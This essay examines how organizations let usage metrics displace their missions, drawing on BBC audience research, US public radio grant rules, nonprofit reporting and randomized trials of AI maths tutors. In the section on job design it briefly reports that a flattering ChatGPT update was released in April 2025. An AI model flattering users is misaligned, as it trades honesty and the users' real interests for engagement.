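These experiments give decent evidence that performance pay encourages surrogation, and that using several measures or giving managers a real choice can reduce it. They are less informative about how often surrogation happens at a broadcaster or a charity. Akinyele's participants first saw the company's strategy that day, while a charity worker may have spent ten years with the mission. That experience might make the worker less likely to mistake the measure for the mission, or years of weekly usage reports might make the mistake more likely.

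### Pressure without bonuses

Careers, job descriptions, recruitment and imitation can all turn a usage figure into a working metric, even where everyone earns a fixed salary. Theory and observation of particular organizations support each of these explanations, but none has experimental support comparable to that for surrogation.

For people on a fixed salary, career prospects are the closest thing to a bonus, and they may work hard to impress whoever decides on their next promotion or job. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, applied this idea to government agencies and found that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives. Outsiders judge an official's talent by results, and with several missions they can't easily tell whether a poor result reflects low ability or attention spent elsewhere. Effort therefore does less for the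 official's reputation, which gives the official less reason to work hard. The problem is worse when the mission is vague and outsiders aren't sure what the agency is trying to do.

An engagement metric gives ambitious people an achievement they can show future employers. Any employer understands "I doubled the audience," but preventing a misleading publication is harder to show because nothing was published. This is a natural extension of the argument by Dewatripont and colleagues, who did not study audience figures. They compared their predictions with well-known patterns in government bureaucracies, which is a looser check than following officials' careers.

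They also found that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission, possibly because fellow professionals supply a second audience. A journalist can build a reputation among other journalists for a careful investigation that few people read. If this explanation is right, it matters a great deal which profession an organization recruits from, since a product manager's peers may admire growth above everything else.

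How an organization divides its work can have a similar effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in their model, the employer should make each task the responsibility of one person. The employer should also put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job with strong incentives, and the rest into another with weaker ones. By this reasoning, it is reasonable to give a growth team a user target as long as another team is responsible for what users get out of the service.

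Organizations can easily adopt only half of this design. They give the growth team a target, a budget and a weekly report, but treat the mission as a shared responsibility and leave it out of everyone's job description. When a choice would raise use but harm users in some way, the growth team is ready to argue for it, while any objection depends on somebody speaking up. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result doesn't cover this situation, because the employer in their model already knows the value of both tasks and designs the jobs accordingly. Having no one responsible for the mission plausibly makes drift more likely, but assigning someone isn't enough to prevent it. OpenAI had a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone in April 2025, and released the flattering update despite that team's doubts.

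In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike, even when the similarity doesn't make them more efficient. Besides imitation, one reason they gave was that organizations hire from the same places. New hires bring habits from their last employer, including a sense of which numbers a competent manager watches. OpenAI, for example, recruited product leaders from consumer technology companies. Such people may be very good at their jobs, and an organization needs them if it has a useful service that hardly anyone can figure out. But Chaigneau and Sahuguet recommend managers whose leanings offset the metric, and these managers' training pushes them in the same direction as the metric.

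DiMaggio and Powell argued that organizations copy others when they are uncertain, especially when their own goals are ambiguous. They described a large public television station that reorganized into divisions like those of a business. The new structure duplicated some services, and the station's executives doubted that it was more efficient. They adopted it because they thought it would impress the companies that sponsored programs or might become partners. DiMaggio and Powell treated outside pressure as a separate explanation, which would include a grant-maker that asks every applicant for user numbers.

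The television station is one case, and it copied an organizational chart rather than a metric. DiMaggio and Powell offered their claims about uncertainty as hypotheses for others to test. Copying a metric can also be rational, since a small charity can't afford to develop its own and a widely used one at least allows comparison. But the metric may have worked elsewhere for reasons that don't apply to the charity. A company that sells advertising can earn money from a return visit without knowing why the person came back. An advice service needs to know the reason, and the borrowed dashboard may not record it.

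## What happened when public broadcasters began counting audiences?

The BBC broadcast for almost fourteen years without studying its audience systematically. It went on the air in November 1922, and its first listener research officer, Robert Silvey, started work in October 1936. Until then it relied mainly on advisory committees, newspaper critics and letters. By 1927 it was receiving more than 50,000 letters a year. Silvey distrusted them because people rarely wrote unless they felt strongly about a program.

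This ignorance was partly a matter of principle. *BBC Audience Research Reports* (Nicholas, 2006) explains that John Reith, the director general, thought a public broadcaster owed every listener something across its whole schedule, rather than owing the largest number of people what pleased them at any given hour. He feared that audience figures would lead the BBC to broadcast what people already liked and neglect what they might come to like.

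Audience figures record people's current tastes but not the tastes they might acquire over five years. When the BBC first surveyed listeners' preferences, shortly before the Second World War, 93% liked variety shows and 8% liked chamber music. A manager who scheduled by those percentages would have dropped chamber music, leaving other listeners little chance to develop a taste for it.

### A thermometer and a barometer

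Some of Reith's program makers wanted to know more about their listeners, and by 1930 the head of drama, Val Gielgud, was pressing for systematic research. In January 1936 the BBC's General Advisory Council agreed to a deliberately small research program. Stephen Tallents, who ran public relations, had told the council that research must be controlled so that it "never developed from a servant into a master". The new section's only real instruction was that its findings would not determine future policy.

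Because of this warning, Silvey had his staff find out who was listening and what they thought, but left it to others to decide whether to act on the findings. He compared the research to map-making and the decisions to navigating.

Silvey also measured opinion separately from audience size, calling the first measure the "thermometer" and the second the "barometer". For the first thermometer, 350 people who liked radio drama filled in a questionnaire about each play or feature they heard over three months. For the barometer, 2,000 listeners, chosen at random from 47,000 volunteers, kept weekly logs of the variety shows they heard in the autumn of 1937. Silvey's appeals included the phrase "No Duty-Listening please", because people who know they must report on programs may listen to more of them. The volunteers did listen to more variety than other people, but a control group showed that their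 preferences among the shows were typical. Silvey could therefore rank the shows by popularity without knowing how many people had heard each one.

The early surveys were especially useful where managers had been generalizing from their own lives. Some senior staff had long maintained that "nobody dines before 8". In the winter of 1937–38, a survey of 3,000 households, 44% of which replied, found that most people had finished their evening meal before seven.

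The war raised a more serious question about when to broadcast the midday news. In 1939 the BBC had put a new bulletin at noon, and several officials defended their preferred hour by citing their own servants as typical workers. Silvey's staff instead surveyed 3,800 urban householders. Among working people who went home for their midday meal, 57% were home at one o'clock and only 16% at noon. The BBC moved the bulletin to one, where it reached up to 40% of adults, or more than 13 million people.

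Nicholas calls moving the news to one o'clock a startling breach with BBC tradition that nobody pointed out at the time. But it's hard to call the move metric drift, because the news was much the same at either hour and far more people could hear it at one.

The figures could also be badly wrong. From December 1939, interviewers asked 800 people a day what they had heard the day before. One night in August 1940, an air raid shut down the whole service at 10:06, but the results showed 5.5% of adults, or about 1.8 million people, listening to a program of gramophone records at 10:40.

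Nicholas finds no evidence that ratings drove BBC policy during the war, although program makers worked with audience research in mind and redesigned one show, *Music While You Work*, around it. Managers also used the figures to resist ministers who wanted particular speakers or time slots. But it was easier to keep research subordinate to policy because the BBC had no domestic competitor and its main rivals for listeners were enemy stations.

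### Competition and the overnight ratings

Television lost that protection in 1955, when the advertising-funded network ITV launched. In the BBC's *Listening and Viewing in the Sixties*, Silvey reported the BBC's share of viewing over four years.

| April to March | BBC share among viewers who could receive both | BBC share of all viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 38% | 46% |
| 1961–62 | 43% | 45.5% |
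| 1962–63 | 48% | 50.5% |
| 1963–64 | 46% | 47.5% |

In 1960–61, viewers who could receive both the BBC and ITV spent 62% of their viewing time on ITV. The BBC's share of all viewing was higher than its share among these viewers because one viewer in eight could still receive only the BBC. The next year, the BBC gained ground among viewers with both channels, but its share of all viewing slipped because fewer people could receive only the BBC. An actors' dispute weakened ITV's programs for part of 1961–62, but the BBC kept most of its gains after the dispute ended.

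Even these figures may overstate the BBC's audience, because the BBC measured viewing by interview while ITV used meters. Wyatt, a former BBC chief executive, writes in *Survival of the fittest* that the BBC's method always produced larger estimates of BBC audiences. Wyatt recalls that many colleagues hoped to resist a single metered system because they expected it to lower their official figures. The system arrived in 1981 and did lower them.

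For the next ten years, the full weekly report appeared ten days after the week it covered, so a channel controller might broadcast two or three episodes of a new series before seeing any estimate of its audience. In the autumn of 1991, the BBC began to get figures the next morning. Wyatt thinks the spread of multi-channel homes changed television far more, but he marks the start of television's new era with the arrival of these overnight figures. The first question about a new program changed from "was it any good?" to "how did it do?"

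Controllers began moving programs away from strong shows on rival channels, pushing some into late slots, and waiting for a set or two of overnight figures before ordering another series. Wyatt can't remember the BBC canceling a show in mid-run because of its overnight figures. He does remember at least two shows in the 1980s that a controller canceled during production for being too poor to broadcast, so controllers could treat a show more harshly for poor quality than for low ratings.

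Wyatt's article is one executive's recollection, and he doesn't say that programs got worse. He points out that controllers' jobs included judging a program's likely appeal as well as its quality, so they had good reason to want the figures. But his account suggests that Silvey's separation of research from decisions had depended partly on the figures arriving late. The overnight figures counted viewers, as the weekly report did, but they arrived early enough for controllers to use them in their decisions.

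### The Appreciation Index

The BBC measured audiences' opinions of its programs as well as audience size. From 1941, panels of 500 volunteers gave programs marks out of ten, and the average, expressed as a percentage, became the Appreciation Index. A program with a small audience can score as well as one with a huge audience, so the index disadvantages programs for minority tastes much less than ratings do.

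The index had more influence where ratings were missing. Television controllers had overnight ratings as well as the index, but the radio industry's audience survey isn't detailed enough to measure single episodes, as Benson (2014) notes in *An investigation into BBC Radio 4 comedy appreciation ratings (AIs)*. The index was therefore the only recognized objective figure for how a radio episode had done, and it informed decisions about which comedies to commission. The BBC also published each station's average score every quarter as a sign of quality.

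Benson analyzed more than 650,000 responses and found that an average describes them poorly, particularly for comedy. The scores didn't cluster around a single typical value, and individual listeners used the scale differently. If everyone gives one show 7 out of 10, while half the listeners give another show 10 and the other half give it 4, both shows get an index score of 70. Yet the second may be the better use of public money, since it is somebody's favorite program and commercial stations might not risk it.

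The index also covers only people who listened. If a show permanently drives away the half of its audience that dislikes it, its score may rise the following week because only the fans are left. Replacing ratings with approval scores would therefore have misled BBC managers in a different way, though probably a less damaging one for a broadcaster with a duty to serve small audiences.

### What American stations learned from their listeners

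Public radio in the United States consists of local stations, many of them at universities, that are funded by donations, sponsorship and, until 2025, federal grants. NPR, a nonprofit network, supplies many of their best-known programs. Some managers resisted audience research for much the same reason as Reith, seeing it as a victory of the market over social and cultural aims. *Guys in suits with charts* (Stavitsky, 1995) describes how the research nevertheless became an accepted and essential part of management during the 1980s.

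David Giovannoni, who had run NPR's audience research department before setting up his own firm, led three major studies over 13 years. He combined people's diaries of what they listened to with questionnaires about their attitudes. John Sutton, a former NPR research director, explains the last of the studies in Current's *How the Audience 98 study still applies in public radio's digital era* (2023).

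One of its main measures was loyalty, the share of a person's total radio listening that goes to one station. Someone who listens to the radio for ten hours a week and spends four of them with the local public station has a loyalty of 40%. More loyal listeners were more likely to donate. Donations also depended on how much people said they would miss the station, more than on a wish to do good. The researchers then compared what each program raised in donations and sponsorship with its cost, for each hour that somebody spent listening, so a manager could compare a jazz show with a news program in dollars.

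Audience 98 also found that nearly 67% of listeners came from groups, defined by values and attitudes, that made up only about 20% of the population. People in those groups were therefore about eight times as likely to listen as everyone else. Managers could read this as a reason to serve those groups better or to make something for everyone else, and Sutton presents both as legitimate choices. But managers had an estimate of future donations only for the groups that already listened most.

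Many stations moved from music toward news and talk. In an interview with On the Media, a public radio program, Giovannoni agreed that the balance had shifted and that threats to federal funding had pushed stations to examine their schedules. He added that many stations had improved or expanded their music instead. He said some programs attracted a station's own listeners while others drove them away, and he called replacing the programs that drove listeners away "an improvement in the public service".

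A station can pass that test while serving fewer people. Suppose it has 10,000 regular listeners and broadcasts a Sunday hour for Italian-Americans. The program draws 500 of the regulars and 1,500 people who listen to nothing else on the station. If the manager replaces it with the usual weekday music, perhaps 3,000 regulars listen. The audience for that hour rises from 2,000 to 3,000 and the regulars become more loyal, but the number of people the station serves in a week falls from 11,500 to 10,000.

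The interviewer, Bob Garfield, asked whether public radio's job was to serve the under-served. Giovannoni replied that there was also a vast under-served audience for intelligent, civil news. That is a good answer, because commercial radio also neglects people outside minority audiences. But neither his answer nor more listening data would settle which neglected audience a station should serve in a given hour. Giovannoni said each station had to ask whether it was more valuable to offer something people couldn't get elsewhere.

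In Arizona Public Media's *Cue Sheet* (2006), James Reel accused Giovannoni of moving stations away from unserved audiences to enlarge the pool of donors. He argued that the spread of news and talk had left little to distinguish public stations from commercial radio, and he blamed this imitation for the decline in listener loyalty that Giovannoni had reported. The column is an attack and offers no data on the cause of the decline. But Audience 98 supports one of Reel's premises, that people are more likely to donate to something they would miss.

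### Federal grants with an audience test

For about two decades, stations also had an official reason to watch their ratings. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which distributed federal money to stations, tied its grants to audience size or fundraising. Conciatore (1997), in *Radio stations sharpen their formats to keep CPB grants*, traces the rule to 1995, when Republicans in Congress were attacking waste in public broadcasting. A task force first proposed judging stations by ratings alone, a test that 80 to 90 of them would have failed. After stations protested, the task force let them qualify through community financial support instead, and the number at risk fell to about 35. CPB adopted the rule in January 1996.

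CPB's *FY 2015 Radio Community Service Grant General Provisions and Eligibility Criteria* (2014) gives a later version of the formula:

listening index = average audience × 10,000 / population in the coverage area

The average audience is the number of people listening during a typical quarter-hour. A news station whose signal covered 2 million people could qualify with an index of 17, or an average of 3,400 listeners, or by raising 56 cents per resident, a total of $1.12 million. A station in the same area with another format needed only 2,000 listeners or $540,000, so by then a station that switched to news had to meet a higher standard.

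CPB exempted some stations, including those that were the only broadcaster within 50 miles, and halved the targets for stations with large minority audiences. A station that failed once had to spend part of its grant on improvements such as audience research or new programs. After a third consecutive failure, it lost the grant. Twenty years after CPB adopted the rule, NPR Illinois' *Mission Control* (2016) reported that the station had again exceeded the qualifying levels, so the rule was still in force.

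The choice of average audience over reach mattered because one person who listens for four hours adds as much to the average as four people who listen for an hour each. KPCC, in Pasadena, typically ranked ninth among all public radio stations for the number of different people who tuned in, according to its manager. But its average audience was too small for the Los Angeles area, which put a $175,000 grant at risk. The station replaced its daytime mix of big band music and older jazz with news and talk.

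The manager thought the rule had pushed KPCC into "a more uniform format which looks more like commercial radio", but that the new morning show had carried important community discussions and the change seemed "pretty healthy". KPCC also kept a Latino music program whose host urged young listeners to stay in school, even though the program served a different audience from the news.

WFUV, in New York, raised its average audience from 4,200 to 9,800. It dropped a national news program and some ethnic programming, including a show for Italian-Americans. "We've had to abandon audience," its manager said. But WFUV had begun its overhaul before hearing that its grant was in danger, and the manager thought the ethnic shows might have been dropped anyway. Without the threat to its grant, the station probably would have kept the news program because no other station in the area carried it, even though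 it cut WFUV's ratings by two-thirds.

In Orlando, the threat to the grant mostly changed who had power. Conciatore (1998) reports in *The amazing shrinking "dis list"* that WUCF's manager had long wanted to cancel Indian, French, Italian and Jewish music shows, but the professors who hosted them were too powerful to remove. Then outside consultants told the university that it could lose more than $100,000 a year. WUCF cancelled the shows and a midday talk program. The average audience rose from 1,400 to 1,600, and the number of different listeners rose from 20,000 to 31,000.

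WUCF complicates both sides of the argument. The station lost programs that probably had no substitute on local radio, but its audience grew by more than half. The old schedule had survived partly because its hosts had influence at the university, not only because it served the station's mission. Nobody seems to have measured what the shows meant to their listeners.

By early 1998 only six stations had lost part of their grants, and CPB had excused nearly 20 more that were trying hard to comply. Rick Madden of CPB argued that the rule had benefited listeners by making stations examine their programming properly, and that Congress was entitled to know whether public money was doing a reasonable job. These cases show that the rule affected programming decisions, but not by how much, because they come from interviews with managers of struggling stations and there was no comparable group of stations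 without the rule.

### Shorter stories and the end of federal money

By late summer 2024, NPR was dealing with an average 22% fall in ratings since 2017. Nieman Reports' *Mixed Signals* describes a memo to stations from NPR's editor-in-chief, Edith Chapin. Over-65s were the only age group still growing in the broadcast audience, and Chapin wanted to secure listeners between 40 and 64. Stories would run for less than five minutes and emphasize "personal relevance", with more on subjects such as health, personal finance, space and joy.

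NPR said it was not retreating from politics or other core subjects, and that research showed the style kept people listening. One of its vice presidents said the aim was to get regular listeners to "listen longer and more frequently". That is an engagement target, but a four-minute story may inform people better than an eight-minute one that they switch off. Identifying drift would require checking how many of the stories that editors thought deserved eight minutes were given that long.

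Then Congress removed the federal money. *Congress Votes To Approve Funding Elimination To Corporation For Public Broadcasting* (Venta, 2025) reports that the House passed the measure 216 to 213 in July 2025, taking $1.1 billion from CPB over two years. CPB began to wind down, and *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Makes Final Community Service Grant Payments* (TV Technology, 2025) reports its plan to close at the end of September with only a skeleton staff remaining. The federal audience test lost its force when the grants ended. Stations probably depend more on their ratings now, because they need more from donors, and Audience 98 found that people who listen more are more likely to give.

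People in public radio still disagree about what to count. In Current's *You just have to accept that public radio really isn't interested in saving itself* (2026), the podcast producer Eric Nuzum recalls that stations used to measure their public service by their share of radio listening. Nuzum thinks this no longer makes sense, and complains that most stations still get at least 90% of their audience engagement and revenue from broadcasting. Madalyn Painter of St. Louis Public Radio replied that her station had gone from 5 journalists to 30 in twenty years, had won more awards and now had a larger audience online than on air. Another reader dismissed the awards and the online figures as meaningless. None of the three offered evidence about what listeners had learned.

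### Programs for the home page

European broadcasters face a similar choice as viewers move to streaming. *Public Service Media in the Age of Platforms* (Johnson, Bruun and colleagues, 2025) examines ten public service broadcasters through 81 interviews, official documents and an analysis of their programming. The study found that commissioners were concentrating on a few popular kinds of program that could bring people to a streaming service and keep them there. An ITV executive called the big shows that attract attention "fireworks" and the long-running series that hold it "bonfires".

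In November 2023, the researchers recorded which programs viewers saw on each streaming service's home page before scrolling. Most were drama, entertainment and documentaries, while the same broadcasters' evening television schedules had a wider range, including news. This was a snapshot, and some broadcasters put online news elsewhere, such as the separate news site run by VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. But someone who opens only the streaming service could easily miss news they might have come across between programs on an evening channel.

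The interviews help explain the pattern. Some broadcasters put strategies for retaining viewers ahead of social and cultural benefits, and often justified growth as a way to stay universal. A BBC data scientist said the corporation measured the range of genres in its recommendations but didn't explicitly optimize for it.

The pattern appeared at broadcasters with different funding models, though the consequences of resisting it differ. ITV said that it lost money on *Mr Bates vs. the Post Office*, a drama about a British scandal. The program provoked debate in Parliament and brought new users to ITV's streaming service. It was a triumph by most standards of public service, but the loss was also a warning for a company that depends on advertising.

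VRT, by contrast, has an official mandate to develop recommendations that broaden viewers' tastes. Its system scores each viewer from zero, for watching only one kind of program, to 100, for watching every kind. It then suggests programs slightly outside the viewer's habits. This is close to Reith's idea of offering people what they might come to like. A VRT researcher admitted that it would be "much easier" to give people more of the same. The score still records only what people watch, and the report gives no results showing that their tastes widened.

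VRT's contract with the Flemish government also requires it to measure the direct social impact that viewers attribute to its programs. For *Godforsaken*, a documentary about abuse in the church, VRT asked whether the program had provoked political debate and made difficult subjects easier to discuss. Johnson and colleagues found that broadcasters in larger countries with less specific rules tended to treat popularity as impact.

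### The people a broadcaster misses

The case for letting audience figures influence these decisions is strong. A broadcaster funded by nearly every household owes something to all of them, and it can't inform people who never watch or listen. If it loses most of the public, excellent programs for the rest don't fulfill its duty to serve everyone. Such programs may even make the funding less fair, because poorer households end up paying for the tastes of richer ones.

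Audience figures for particular groups can reveal this failure even when totals conceal it. *Mare Fuori*, a drama set in a juvenile prison, averaged 1.6 million viewers in its first season on the Italian public broadcaster RAI and 1.2 million in its second, while its share of viewers aged 15 to 34 rose from 7.4% to nearly 13%. A manager who knew only the total might have canceled the series at that point. After it became a hit on Netflix, RAI released the third season first on its own streaming service, where it became the most-watched program in the service's history.

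The BBC eventually adopted a framework that judged its services on reach, quality, impact and value, so audience size was only part of the assessment. Value proved hard to measure without measuring usage again. In *Public interest*, McQuater quotes Nick North, the BBC's director of audiences, as saying that it measured success by the number of people "getting enough from the BBC". That meant people who used it on several days a week, across different services and for different needs. A research panel that tracked viewing, listening and online use together helped the BBC decide how much was enough.

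This is still an engagement metric, but it rewards different behavior from total viewing. If a devoted viewer goes from 25 hours a week to 30, total viewing rises by five hours and North's count stays the same. The BBC can raise the count only by reaching people who get little from the BBC. Its researchers looked for these people and found that some working-class audiences had, in North's words, "drifted away from the BBC or we've drifted away from them". The BBC used this research in decisions about commissioning and the tone of its news. But a person can use the BBC on several days a week and get little good from it, so the count is more useful for identifying people the BBC neglects than for showing that it benefits the people it reaches.

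Audience counts also include only people whom a survey can reach. WYPL in Memphis, one of the six stations that lost part of their federal grants, was a reading service for the blind. CPB relied on ratings from paper diaries, and WYPL's manager pointed out that most of its listeners couldn't read a diary or physically fill one in. The station didn't ask listeners for donations either, because it belonged to a free public library. It began carrying television news audio for part of the day, and its ratings rose.

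## Why do nonprofits report users instead of results?

WYPL's blind listeners paid nothing for the station, and CPB, which helped fund it, judged it by a figure that left most of them out. Many charities are likewise funded and judged by someone other than the people they serve. A barber who gives bad haircuts loses customers and income. A charity that gives bad reading lessons may lose learners, but its income comes from a foundation that has never sat in on a class. That income depends on the charity's own report to the foundation rather than on what learners choose to spend.

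A count of users suits that report well. It is ready before the next grant decision, the foundation can check it against registers or server logs, and it allows a rough comparison between very different applicants. An outcome figure comes later and may be disappointing. A charity that honestly reports a small effect has to compete for money with one that reports 10,000 learners and no outcome figure, so both have a reason not to measure outcomes.

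Funders ask for results. *Measuring Social Change* (Ebrahim, 2019) describes a nonprofit sector that had spent a decade preoccupied with "impact" and accountability. But a charity that can't observe its outcomes may respond by relabeling its user count as "lives changed", which gives the funder less information than the plain count did.

### Which results a charity can answer for

*Putting the brakes on impact* (Ebrahim and Rangan, 2010) argues that it is "neither feasible nor desirable" for every organization to measure its impact. *What Impact?* (Ebrahim and Rangan, 2014) makes the case again, defining impact as lasting change in people's lives and societies, and says that some organizations would do better to measure outputs. According to *Measuring Social Change*, the right measure depends on how certain the organization is about cause and effect and how much control it has over the outcome.

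Vaccination is an example of the first condition. Medical trials have already established that a measles vaccine prevents measles, so a charity that delivers doses doesn't need to prove it again in every village. It can count doses, provided it also checks that they stayed cold and went to children of the right age. Ebrahim recommends combining output counts with quality control for organizations that deliver one focused service in a standard way. Other organizations combine several services, such as training, childcare and job placement, in a predictable sequence to produce an outcome. They control more of what leads to that outcome, so funders can more fairly ask them about it.

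Unlike the dose count, a count of website users is usually not backed by evidence that opening the site produces the benefit, or by checks on the quality of each visit. A charity that would rather not know its results can also use the framework as an excuse and call them unmeasurable. Mathematics teaching is a good test of that excuse because schools already measure the outcome several times a year.

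### Khan Academy's recommended dose

Khan Academy is a nonprofit that offers online lessons and practice. Donors and partner school districts pay for it, teachers assign the work, and students do it. Its president, Ginny Lee, wrote in *Learn, Improve, Repeat* (2019), a report to supporters, that the number of students it reached was "only the first step". Khan Academy was also tracking how many students in its partner districts used it for at least the recommended 120 minutes a month. This is a more demanding measure than reach, but it is still an output, and its value depends on whether those minutes cause learning.

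In a 2022 study of 99 districts by three Khan Academy researchers, students who used the program as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week, gained 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Laurence Holt pointed out in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) that only 4.7% of the students had used it that much. If the other 95.3% gained nothing, the average gain across all students was 0.26 × 0.047, or about 0.012 standard deviations. Holt found the same qualifier, "as recommended" or "as designed", in favorable studies of three competing products.

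Even the 0.26 gain among the 4.7% may not have come from the software. Suppose 100 students are given a program that teaches nothing. Twenty are motivated and would improve by 10 points anyway, while the other 80 would improve by 5. Five students reach the recommended minutes, and four of them are motivated. Those five improve by an average of 9 points and the remaining 95 by about 5.8, so the useless program appears to add more than 3 points. This is a selection effect, in which the students who choose to use a product heavily differ from the others in ways that also affect their results. Holt quotes a teacher who said that motivated students "are more likely to choose to use Khan".

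Khan Academy has tried to deal with this by comparing students with themselves. In a post about a later study, it explained that randomized trials are not always feasible, so its researchers followed the same students for two years. They found that students who increased their use also improved more on a standard test. This method removes the effect of any trait that stays the same, such as a lifelong liking for mathematics, but not the effect of a change in the student. A student who decides in September to take mathematics seriously will probably practice more and learn more, whatever software the school uses.

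A stronger study, quoted in On EdTech's *Interesting reads this week* (2026), used data on 214,000 students over three years. Its researchers compared classes that the same teacher taught in years of heavier and lighter use, rather than comparing individual students. Test scores rose even at about 11 minutes a week, and extra use brought roughly proportional gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives the estimate as 0.0047 standard deviations for each hour of practice over a year. At 30 minutes a week, a 36-week school year includes 18 hours of practice, for a gain of about 0.085, a third of the 0.26 in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different students and years, but it suggests that much of the earlier figure came from existing differences between heavy and light users.

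The same estimate is evidence against Holt's harsher conclusion that everyone below the threshold gains little, if anything. Eleven minutes a week would produce a gain of about 0.03 standard deviations. This is small, but ordinary students would get it too, and it is more than twice the 0.012 that follows from assuming only heavy users benefit. Teachers may have changed other things in the years when they used the software more, so the study reduces selection bias but doesn't eliminate it.

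The choice of threshold can make the same usage look like success or failure. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI math tutor that an Arizona district offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, the more common recommendation. A nonprofit could truthfully tell a funder that either 50% or 6% of students used the product enough. Neither figure shows whether Goblins caused the higher scores, and Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to pay for a randomized trial to find out.

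### The Tennessee trial

Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's software over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They randomly chose grades within them to use it in the daily sessions the schools already held for students behind in math. The software came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included competing software.

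Chance decided which grades took part, so keen students were about as likely to be in either group. The students with Khan Academy practiced on it for about 30 minutes a week and gained 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The gain was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 in the second, but the trial was too small to show that this difference was real. The effects were modest, but the license cost about $15 per student. Intensive human tutoring typically produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year and costs several thousand dollars.

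Students left the remedial software sessions once they had caught up, and by the final term 40% of those in the study were no longer scheduled for them. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the comparison. Dropping them would have meant comparing the control group with only the students the program had helped least. A charity that reports only on its active users leaves out successes like these.

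In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the program's founder, Sal Khan, calls 0.14 standard deviations the more important result. He says the researchers got it by isolating the students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, but they actually divided the second-year effect on everybody, 0.084, by the share of the time that students were in the sessions, 0.61. This assumes that students who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some.

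Khan's preference is still reasonable for some purposes, such as telling a parent whose child will attend all year what attending does. A district deciding what to buy needs to know the effect on everyone it will pay for. Khan was also open about the trial's less welcome finding, which was about the AI tutor.

In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match sent Khanmigo at least one message, which would look like nearly universal adoption in a report to donors. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Far more just gave an answer to a question Khanmigo had asked, and some students asked it for jokes.

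The tutor probably contributed little to the gains, which were about what earlier research would predict for the same amount of practice without AI. Students who chatted more did not learn more after the researchers accounted for the skills they had mastered, though selection could affect this comparison too, since nobody randomly assigned the amount of chatting. Chalkbeat reported that Khan had already described the tutor as a "non-event" for most students. Khan Academy has redesigned it to join in automatically during practice.

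Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement is the binding constraint, meaning that AI tutoring will achieve more only if students use it more. Their trial showed that students rarely used the tutor, but not that more conversation would have taught them more. Other experiments have found different effects from extra use. In one that Oreopoulos and Low cite, human tutors got children to use a reading platform more without raising their achievement. But *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, studied 83 boarding schools in India that all had access to Khan Academy and found large gains from supervising its use more closely. Khan puts the effect at 0.45 standard deviations. Redesigning Khanmigo to start conversations will almost certainly increase the number of conversations, so a higher count won't show whether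 students learned more.

### Trials in Maryland and Sierra Leone

Two other trials of AI tutors had much larger effects, in opposite directions. At the University of Maryland, the provost wanted evidence before giving a new AI assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned instructors to teach with or without the assistant in the fall of 2025. In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes to ordinary lessons or to eight weeks in which teachers built half their lessons around Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google reports the results in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026).

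| Trial | Who decided on use | Use of the AI tutor | Effect on learning (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Schools scheduled practice, students chose whether to ask the tutor | 96% tried it, few used it often | +0.06 to +0.08 a year, from practice and tutor together |
| Maryland | Students | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |
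| Sierra Leone | Teachers | 69% had at least 12 hours | +0.26 after eight weeks |

The Maryland result is hard to explain by students' use of the assistant. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If all of that loss fell on the 15% of students who opened the assistant, they lost an average of 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 3rd percentile, yet about 40% of those users had only one session. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such low use makes the findings implausible on their face. Bartanen adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, so for most students it just gave answers.

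Access to the assistant might have affected even students who never opened it, perhaps by making them more comfortable using other chatbots. But each group had only 15 instructors, and instructors differ in how they grade and how much online work they assign, so a few unusual ones could explain much of the difference. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning, and somewhat better evidence that offering this one did not help.

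Ordinary online course activity, such as discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, was also 0.90 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant. If the assistant displaced that work, its own logs would have shown only the gain in use. If the same share of students used it in a rollout to 40,000, the university would have had about 6,000 users to report.

The Sierra Leone trial gives much better reason to think students benefited, though its margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Google trained the teachers in both groups the same way, and an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The trial tested a package of planned lessons, work in pairs, class discussion and Gemini, so it can't show how much Gemini added. Students who started ahead gained more. By Google's estimates, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one the same distance below average gained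 about 0.06. Google acknowledged this and said it wanted students who started behind to gain more.

Although Google measured an outcome, its report says that high uptake and other signs of engagement "carry just as much promise" as the test scores. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) contrasts the 69% with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software. But Gemini was part of the lesson, and Google calculated the hours mainly from attendance records, so the 69% mostly reflects how many lessons teachers held and how many students attended. Teachers did say that students were enthusiastic and rushed to class, which is better evidence of interest than the hours are.

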